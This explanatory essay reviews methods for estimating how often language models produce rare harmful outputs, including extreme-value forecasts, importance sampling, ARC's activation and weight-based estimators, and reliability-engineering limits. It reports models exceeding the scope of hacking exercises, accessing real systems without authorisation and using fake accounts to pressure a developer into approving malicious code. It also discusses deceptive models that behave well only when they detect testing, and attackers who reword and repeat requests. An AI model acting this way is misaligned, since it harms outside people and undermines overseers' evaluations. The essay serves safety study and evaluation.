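Anthropic's summary of the work by Jones and colleagues compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, which shallow measurements don't reveal. A small test can miss a rare kind of prompt in the same way. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 uses an attack that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain no such attack 99% of the time, and the forecast for a million prompts could still be 6.5%, as in the worked example. But the actual million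 prompts would include about ten that each had a 90% chance of producing a harmful answer.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on prompts that real people had written. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven Qwen and Gemma models, they fitted the line to 44 random prompts and forecast the highest probability among larger random sets. The forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend with model size.

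These are worst cases, and 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. Still, the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in the kind of user cannot explain the errors.

The forecasts don't always err in the same direction, so a tester can't correct them just by adding a safety margin. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar measure on one small Qwen model to forecast results for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 test prompts and too high from 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of how long or how toxic replies would get were too high on average at all three sample sizes. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the fitted line overshoot, while a rare kind of prompt makes it fall short. The shape of the model's tail can cause errors in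 either direction.

They propose fine-tuning the model until the line accurately forecasts its worst scores. On the toxic prompts, a cautious version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and left the model's ordinary answers normal. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this training might lower a model's measured risk without making it safer, for instance by moving a harmful disclosure to later in the answer.

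### Attackers and new uses

The forecast can be further off when the deployment prompts are of a different kind from the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

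They also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures while their highest scores differ by any amount. The proof adds a second, far more dangerous kind of prompt at a rate of about two in every $N$. When $N$ is a million, such prompts barely affect any average, but they determine the worst case in a deployment of a million prompts. Checking that test prompts resemble real ones overall is therefore not enough to predict the worst case.

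If a tester knew only that dangerous prompts would be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, at every level of danger above some threshold, they could allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, that raises the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 16%.

Nobody knows such a limit for attackers. The prompts that Jones and colleagues used came from one model that followed one set of instructions and didn't see the target's replies. Real attackers read the replies, keep the wording that worked and share it, so the most dangerous prompts can become common within days. New uses also change the prompts a model receives. Connecting a chatbot to a company's email, for instance, creates requests that no earlier user could have made.

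Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt and people may use models in new settings, but leave both problems to later work. For many risks, they hope that past prompts will resemble future ones, and suggest collecting test prompts from earlier use or a small trial release. They also propose repeating the forecast after release as new prompts arrive. This would detect gradual change, but a successful new attack could do harm before the next forecast.

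### Forecasts against real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened in ChatGPT. The method, developed at OpenAI, has the new model write the next reply in past conversations with an older model, and uses the share of bad replies as the forecast. It does not use extreme value theory. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

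For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the results. Across three model releases, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

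To separate the effect of changing prompts from other errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, with exactly matching prompts. Most of the large errors remained, so these came from differences between the test software and the live system. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Even WildChat, with conversations at least two years old, gave an average error of 2.4.

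So the assumption of a shared distribution held up fairly well for average rates in successive versions of one chatbot. But usage still shifted. The typical rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

An average over ordinary users may not reflect the most dangerous prompt, which a handful of attackers can easily supply while hardly changing the average. The ChatGPT data also left out business accounts, coding agents and API access. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

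Replaying conversations is still direct sampling, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the excess, as in importance sampling. Even this would miss a failure that arises from a new ability if none of the old conversations triggers it.

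## What if no tested prompt triggers the behaviour?

A forecast from test prompts works only if the behaviour has a measurable probability on some of them. But a model could behave well on every tested input and still fail on inputs that nobody has thought of. In 2024 work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, Wu and Hilton asked how to estimate the share of such inputs without having found one.

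As described earlier, they ran small models with greedy decoding on randomly generated inputs. For a random recipe $D$ and a target token $t$, the quantity to estimate is

$$P = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{the model's top token on } x \text{ is } t\big].$$

Some inputs were strings of random hexadecimal characters. Others began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The most common target tokens had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per random input, so a sample of 65,000 would miss such a token about half the time. The rarest had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

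ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives deceptive alignment as a reason to want such estimates, besides heavy use and changing inputs. A deceptively aligned model looks for signs of training and misbehaves only when it finds none. A tester can't sample real deployment inputs in advance, but could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would act catastrophically on inputs drawn from it.

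That probability could be very small. If only one particular ten-token phrase triggers the behaviour, and the recipe picks each token uniformly at random from 50,000, the phrase has a probability of about 1 in $10^{47}$, which is too small for any practical amount of sampling to find it.

### Searching for a triggering input

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of answers. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweight the inputs that trigger it.

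Independent-token search uses gradients, which indicate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position separately, so it can miss triggers that depend on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. Random-walk search can find such combinations because it starts from a random input and replaces one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's logit.

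Both methods return zero if they never find a triggering input, even when the probability is easy to estimate another way. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the function as random, the probability of that output is 1 in $2^{256}$.

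The choice of method also matters for training, because developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With a search method, this means finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needs no example of the failure could make failures less likely even when no search has found them.

### From n activations to n squared

Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind is quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD. It models the activations from which the network computes its logits, and works as follows:

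1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the last activations before the logits, 512 numbers per input.
2. Shift and rescale these activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average activation that would make the target token the most likely one, and note its direction.
4. Split each activation into the part along that direction, $a$, and everything else, $b$.
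5. Combine every input's $a$ with every input's $b$, and compute the share of combinations in which the target token wins.

If $S$ is the set of activations for which the target token wins, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|.$$

With $n = 65{,}536$, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The program doesn't have to check each one, because for any given $b$, the values of $a$ that make the target win form a single interval. It can sort the $a$ values once, then look up how many fall inside the interval for each $b$.

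Suppose the target wins only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large, and each is that large for 1 input in 10,000. About 6.6 of the 65,536 inputs will have a large $a$, and about as many will have a large $b$, but probably none will have both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, or 1 in 100 million, which is the correct probability if $a$ and $b$ are independent.

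Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. If inputs with a large $a$ also had a large $b$ 1% of the time, the true share would be 1 in a million, and QLD's estimate of 1 in 100 million would be 100 times too low. Such rare coincidences hardly affect the overall correlation, so whitening does not remove them. If the two parts were never large together, QLD would still give an estimate of 1 in 100 million for something that cannot happen.

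QLD also improves little on direct sampling unless both parts matter. In an idealised case with bell-curve distributions, Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples QLD needs to reliably give a positive estimate. For a share of 1 in a billion, their formulas give about 32,000 samples if $a$ and $b$ contribute equally and 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, QLD needs a billion samples, the same as direct sampling.

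### Search won the first comparison

Wu and Hilton tested language models with one, two and four layers on eight input recipes, mostly with 256 target tokens each. The table converts their squared errors in log-probability into error factors, so a factor of 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk search | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
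| Independent-token search | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's logit gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Best single guess for all tokens | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

Both search methods beat QLD on average at every model size. Independent-token search got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. Giving QLD many more samples improved it, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the search methods. They conclude that the independence assumption is what limits QLD.

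These error factors make all the methods look more accurate than they are. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a three-parameter curve fitted to the true shares. This corrected consistent overestimates and underestimates and replaced zeros with a small positive number. A tester facing an unknown failure couldn't make the same adjustment, because they wouldn't have the true shares.

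### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped the adjustment and added a method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Their method fits a distribution to the observed activations and explores its tail, instead of recombining the activations.

The fitted distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each one heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random. It rejects any move that falls below the current cut-off, and accepts or rejects the others so that the samples follow the fitted distribution. It repeats this with a higher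 cut-off each time until the cut-off reaches zero, above which the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. For example, fifteen rounds at 40% give $0.4^{15}$, or about 1 in a million.

The method doesn't need to find an input that triggers the behaviour, so it seldom returns zero. But it estimates how often the target token ranks first under a fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one and may include activations that no text could produce. The estimates also depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's tails. In Parulekar and Liu's check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with their standard tails, compared with 11 with an ordinary bell curve.

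Splitting also takes a lot of computing. By their count, one estimate for the two-layer model takes about as many arithmetic operations as running that model on 8 million inputs. Each target token needs its own estimate, but a single random input can be used for all of them. The operations needed for 256 estimates would be enough to run the model on about 2 billion random inputs, half as many as Wu and Hilton used to measure the true shares. Splitting makes more sense for a single behaviour with a share near 1 in a billion, which 8 million random inputs would almost certainly miss.

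### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true share $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it equals $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu generalise it to

$$L = p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much more heavily the loss penalises an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two penalties are about equal. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table leaves out $\varepsilon$, which has little effect on errors of this size.

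| Size of error | Loss at α = 1.5, either direction | Loss at α = 2, too low | Loss at α = 2, too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 16 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 59 | 992 | 5.9 |

Suppose one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, while another's are exactly right for 95 tokens in 100 and 1,000 times too low for the other five. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the first method has an average loss of 16 and the second has 3, so the second ranks higher. At $\alpha = 2$, the losses are 3.6 and 50, and the ranking reverses.

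Something similar happened in the experiments, which used the same models and input recipes as Wu and Hilton's. QLD usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on the whole but made some very large underestimates. These are the average losses:

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
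| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing $\alpha$ according to how the estimate will be used. Auditors looking for catastrophic risks might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one danger, while a team with little time to investigate might not. But a heavy penalty for underestimates makes it easy to score well by overestimating. At $\alpha = 2$, estimating every token's probability as 1 in 100,000 would incur a penalty of at most 8.2 per token, close to QLD's best average.

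Neither method measured the shares well. Every true share in the test was within a factor of 100 of 1 in 10 million, so always guessing 1 in 10 million would give an error of at most 16.2 per token at $\alpha = 1.5$. Splitting did worse, averaging 17.3 on its best model. A tester wouldn't know the range in advance, and a few huge errors dominate the averages, so the estimates may still help to rank tokens, but they are not yet reliable as probabilities.

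The search methods did best in the first comparison but came last in this one, with average losses between 225 and 707 at $\alpha = 1.5$. They often found no trigger for the rarest tokens, and this comparison included the resulting estimates of zero. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate of zero for a token with a true share of 1 in 10 million gives a loss of about 300,000, a figure that depends almost entirely on the choice of $\varepsilon$. A sensible tester would treat such a zero as a failed search, so these losses overstate how misleading the estimate would be in practice. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results, so part of its original deficit came from the bug.

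The true shares are uncertain too, because a token with a share of 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference inputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. Among the remaining tokens, its advantage was mostly on the rarer ones.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, random tokens drawn independently, and single-token behaviours. Wu and Hilton point out that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, whereas the failures people worry about involve long answers or plans. They suggest that a second model could judge a long output and end with "yes" or "no", which would turn a complex behaviour into a one-token event. Nobody has shown that QLD or splitting works on the combined system.

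QLD and splitting may also give wrong estimates for deliberate failures, because both learn the distribution of activations from ordinary inputs. If a secret trigger produces an activation pattern that none of those inputs produces, the fitted distribution may give that pattern a probability unrelated to the real one.

### Estimating from the weights

ARC has since turned to methods that infer a model's behaviour from its weights. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrated the idea with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in $10^{18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$.

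ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a model answers a hundred random inputs correctly, an ordinary tester would expect it to answer nearly all inputs correctly. In a mechanistic estimate, only those hundred answers would count as known, unless something in the model's structure explained why it should also be right on the others. This restriction is meant to guard against models that behave well whenever someone is testing them. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

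The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies these networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates those of each layer's activations in turn, along with numbers that describe departures from a bell curve. It does this without running the network on any input.

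To test rare events, they replaced the network's last activation function with one that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so that the average output is a probability. Using as much compute as 5,695 direct samples, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. Direct sampling with the same compute would find no such event 99% of the time. The method outperformed all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities approached 1 in 57 million.

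These networks had four hidden layers with 256 units each. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at estimating ordinary averages. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the methods often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

The main obstacle is that a network with random weights has learned nothing, whereas training can make complicated relationships between many activations important. Cumulant propagation ignores most of these relationships. ARC hopes to watch a network as it trains, record each new piece of structure, and pass this to the estimator as advice. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its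 code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC wants to follow the training because studying the finished model would not be enough if its weights could hide its workings in the same way.

Another gap is that no formula describes real inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot. ARC has launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its estimates, but the contest covers only networks with random weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, compared with about 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-parameter model.

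## When does the gap matter for a safety case?

No method can yet prove from a large model's weights alone that it is safe, so a developer writing a safety case has to decide how much harm could come from failures whose probability hasn't been measured. That depends on how likely the failures are, how many people use the model, and what happens when it fails.

### From a probability to expected harm

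The expected harm over a period is roughly

$$H = N \times p \times u \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $p$ is the behaviour probability averaged over those uses, $u$ is the chance that nothing stops the behaviour before it does damage, and $s$ is the damage it then does. A behavioural evaluation provides evidence only about $p$. If the other factors stay the same, a hundredfold rise in $p$ multiplies $H$ by a hundred, but a hundred times a negligible harm may still be negligible.

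Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and its developer wants severe failures to average fewer than one a year. Without safeguards outside the model, the chance $p$ of a severe failure per answer must be below 1 in 365 billion. By the rule of three, showing this through direct sampling would take about 1.1 trillion answers without a severe failure, which is three years of the chatbot's traffic.

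An average of one failure a year means a 63% chance of at least one failure in a given year. Angell and colleagues treat the average and the chance as nearly equal in a footnote, but this holds only when the average is far below one. For a 95% chance of a year without any failure, the average would have to be about 20 times lower.

An AI agent can fail fairly often even if it almost never goes wrong at any one step. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious lapse at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of at least one lapse in a 1,000-step task is

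$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 1\%.$$

A company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see about 100 failures. A test of 1,000 separate one-step decisions would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, while a test of 300 complete tasks would have a 95% chance of including a failure. Testing whole tasks therefore makes these failures much easier to find, though each trial takes far longer.

At the other extreme, a chatbot might slip a foreign word into one answer in a million. With a billion queries a day, this would happen 1,000 times daily. If each slip wastes ten seconds of a reader's time, the total loss is less than three hours a day, spread over 1,000 people. A developer could reasonably ignore this, and even a hundredfold rise would be a poor reason to delay a release.

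### What testing alone can establish

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

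Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

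Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. They estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

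Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure very high reliability in a system that receives few inputs in use and runs quickly in tests. By their formula, the expected test time is

$$\frac{\text{time per test} \times \text{number of inputs in the period}}{\text{acceptable chance of failure in the period}}.$$

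A chatbot with a billion queries a day has an enormous number of inputs, which cancels much of the benefit of fast testing.

In another respect, language models are harder to test, because further training can change a model's behaviour on every prompt, while a programmer's repair may change a few lines. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a program. A model's clean record before further training is therefore weaker evidence about how it will behave afterwards.

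They also calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a period without failures. Applied to a chatbot, their formula says that after $n$ clean answers, the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After a million clean answers, the chance of no failures is 50% over the next million and about 0.1% over the next billion. Developers know more about their models than this calculation assumes, so they may be justified in expecting better. But a claim far beyond what the test supports depends mostly on that other knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours without seeing a failure. To give even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing, the observer must essentially have believed this before the test.

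Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found that cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. They concluded that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the software that checks the results. That concern applies strongly to language models, because in a test of 1.1 trillion answers, a judge that wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless ones would raise more than 6 billion false alarms.

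Importance sampling needs far fewer answers, but nobody can check its estimates directly at such low probabilities. Even the lowest non-zero estimate mentioned earlier, 1 in 200 billion, is almost twice the limit in the chatbot example.

### Multiplying by the chance of being stopped

A developer who cannot show that $p$ is low enough can instead try to show that $u$ is low. If a filter stops 99% of severe outputs, the limit on $p$ in the chatbot example rises to about 3 in 10 billion, and the number of clean samples needed falls to 11 billion. Showing that the filter works this well is much easier. If it stops all of 300 representative severe outputs, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of severe outputs.

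This calculation is valid only if the filter's miss rate applies to the outputs this model produces when it fails. If the model misbehaves once in a million answers and the filter misses 1% of harmful outputs in a standard test, multiplying gives one unstopped failure in 100 million answers. But if the model fails mostly on requests in languages the filter handles badly, the filter might miss half of the model's harmful outputs. The true rate would then be one in 2 million, 50 times higher.

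Software engineers found a similar problem when they had separate teams write several versions of the same program, hoping that a fault in one would not appear in the others. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

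Importance sampling could help here even if its estimate of $p$ is uncertain. If the tester runs the filter on the proposal model's harmful answers and counts only those the filter misses, the weighted average estimates $p \times u$ without assuming independence. The proposal model may still miss some types of failure.

### Where a hidden shift changes the decision

A developer could tolerate many behaviours of intermediate severity ten times a day but not a thousand times. One example might be a chatbot insulting a user in distress. The table shows how the limits change, assuming a billion queries a day and no safeguards outside the model.

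| Highest acceptable average | Highest acceptable probability | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failures a day | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10 failures a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 failure a month | 1 in 30 billion | 91 billion |
| 1 failure a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

An ordinary evaluation of 1,000 answers would almost certainly find nothing at any of these probabilities. Sampling three million short answers is feasible, since Angell and colleagues drew that many from each of their models. For the second row, an importance-sampling estimate could be the only practical evidence, and Yang and colleagues have tested the method on single tokens about as rare. In the last two rows, a better estimator might reveal a danger, but a low estimate would not show that the model is safe.

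The number of queries in this example is realistic. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Some users also ask more than once. An attacker who sends the same request 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer if the probability per request is 1 in a million, and a 63% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's summary of work by Jones and colleagues describes a similar case, in which an attack fails thousands of times in an evaluation but succeeds after a million attempts in real use.

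A patient attacker would probably also reword the request, since rewording can raise the chance of success far more than repetition usually can. The attacker can combine the two by finding a wording that works once in 10,000 attempts and then repeating it. This works best when success is easy to recognise. For example, an attacker can run hacking code to see if it works, but may be unable to tell whether a chemical recipe is correct.

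When a company runs many copies of one model, the average number of failures may be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one agent will fail about every 100 days, and two will almost never fail on the same day. But the agents could instead all fail together, on one day in a million, because they all read the same web page. The average number of failures is the same, but 10,000 simultaneous failures could do damage that no single failure could.

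A rise can also matter when the current risk is acceptable. A developer might tolerate a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 but still want to know that the rate was 1 in 1,000,000 in the previous version, since further training of the same kind could raise it again.

### When rare outputs do little harm

A top-p cut-off in the deployed system can remove harmful answers that depend on one very unlikely token. The deploying company can count this as a safeguard if it tests with the same cut-off. This argument does not work for models with public weights, because their users choose their own settings.

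A model is also more likely to write one bad sentence by chance than to carry out a long harmful plan. Suppose a plan takes ten harmful steps, each with a 1% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the plan is 1 in $10^{20}$. But a language model's earlier output affects what it writes next, so one harmful step can make the next more likely. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, Qwen2.5-32B took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the researchers inserted the letter for it. If every step after the first had a 98% chance, the chance of completing the plan would be 0.8%. That experiment covered only one action after each letter, so it is still unknown how often a chance lapse grows into a sustained plan, and the answer could change the estimated risk by many orders of magnitude.

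Many failures are also repairable. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing before use cannot show failure rates low enough for systems such as avionics, and asks whether such software has to be that reliable. A chatbot probably does not have to be that reliable when its faults are mild. If users report one failure in 100 and the developer repairs the fault after ten reports, about 1,000 failures will occur before the repair, however rare the fault is. At a billion queries a day, 1,000 failures take one day if the probability of failure per query is one in a million, and 27 years if it is one in 10 billion. Measuring the probability before release would therefore make little difference to the total harm.

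However, if a repair takes a week, the model will fail 7,000 more times at a probability of one in a million and 700,000 more times at 1 in 10,000, so a hidden shift between the two matters again. Waiting for reports also fails when users do not notice the damage, as with a subtle security flaw in a program, or when nobody can undo it. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

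When harmful text is very rare, the judge's mistakes can also outnumber the real cases. This is less of a problem for behaviours that leave a clear record, such as an agent deleting a protected file or contacting a forbidden address, because software can check for them without a language model. These checks may still miss harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

### Random lapses and conditional behaviour

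A rare behaviour may be a random lapse, with a small probability on many prompts, or a conditional behaviour, with a high probability in certain situations and almost none elsewhere. Better estimates of the behaviour's probability on the test prompts help with random lapses, but they help with conditional behaviour only if the tests include the situations that trigger it.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a conditional behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions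 affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. At that rate, ten runs of the exercise would have a 90% chance of showing it at least once. Finding it did not require a rare-event estimator, but a test without internet access would have missed it because the model could not have reached anyone outside.

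The meaning of a rate also depends on the choice of situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

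Anthropic found three of these cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That set left out some transcripts in which a model also had internet access, and one of them contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Its software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

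Three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the larger collection contains far more transcripts in which this kind of failure could not happen or was very unlikely. Neither figure is the probability that a model would break into a real system if someone made the same configuration error again.

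A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder still to measure. Let $r$ be the chance that the model takes a prompt to be a test, $a$ the probability that it misbehaves if it does, and $b$ the probability if it does not. The measured behaviour probability is then

$$p_{\text{test}} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b.$$

Consider two models that never misbehave when they think they are being tested, so $a = 0$.

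| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a test prompt to be a test | 99.9% | 50% |
| Misbehaves when it suspects no test | 50% | 0.1% |
| Measured behaviour probability | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Probability in use, if it takes 5% of real prompts to be tests | 47.5% | 0.095% |

Both models misbehave in one answer in 2,000 during the test, but in use model A misbehaves 500 times as often as model B. Even an exact measurement of the test probability would not distinguish them. If a model recognised every test prompt, that measurement would contain no information about $b$.

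To tell the models apart, a tester needs separate evidence about how often each one recognises a test. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic prompts lower $r$, which brings the measured probability closer to the probability in use.

The AISI incident led to a disagreement of this kind. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that training improved, and the other is that the newer models recognised the evaluation. Running the exercise thousands more times would give a more precise rate for each model, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

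### What developers and evaluators do

Anthropic's 2026 documents already distinguish pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Its April risk report discusses "coherent and context-dependent" misalignment. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The argument about context-dependent misalignment relies on a low $u$ as well as a low $p$ in the expected-harm formula.

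Anthropic lists four reasons to doubt that its models have severe pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Littlewood and Strigini's work suggests how much weight the first reason can bear. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

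$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

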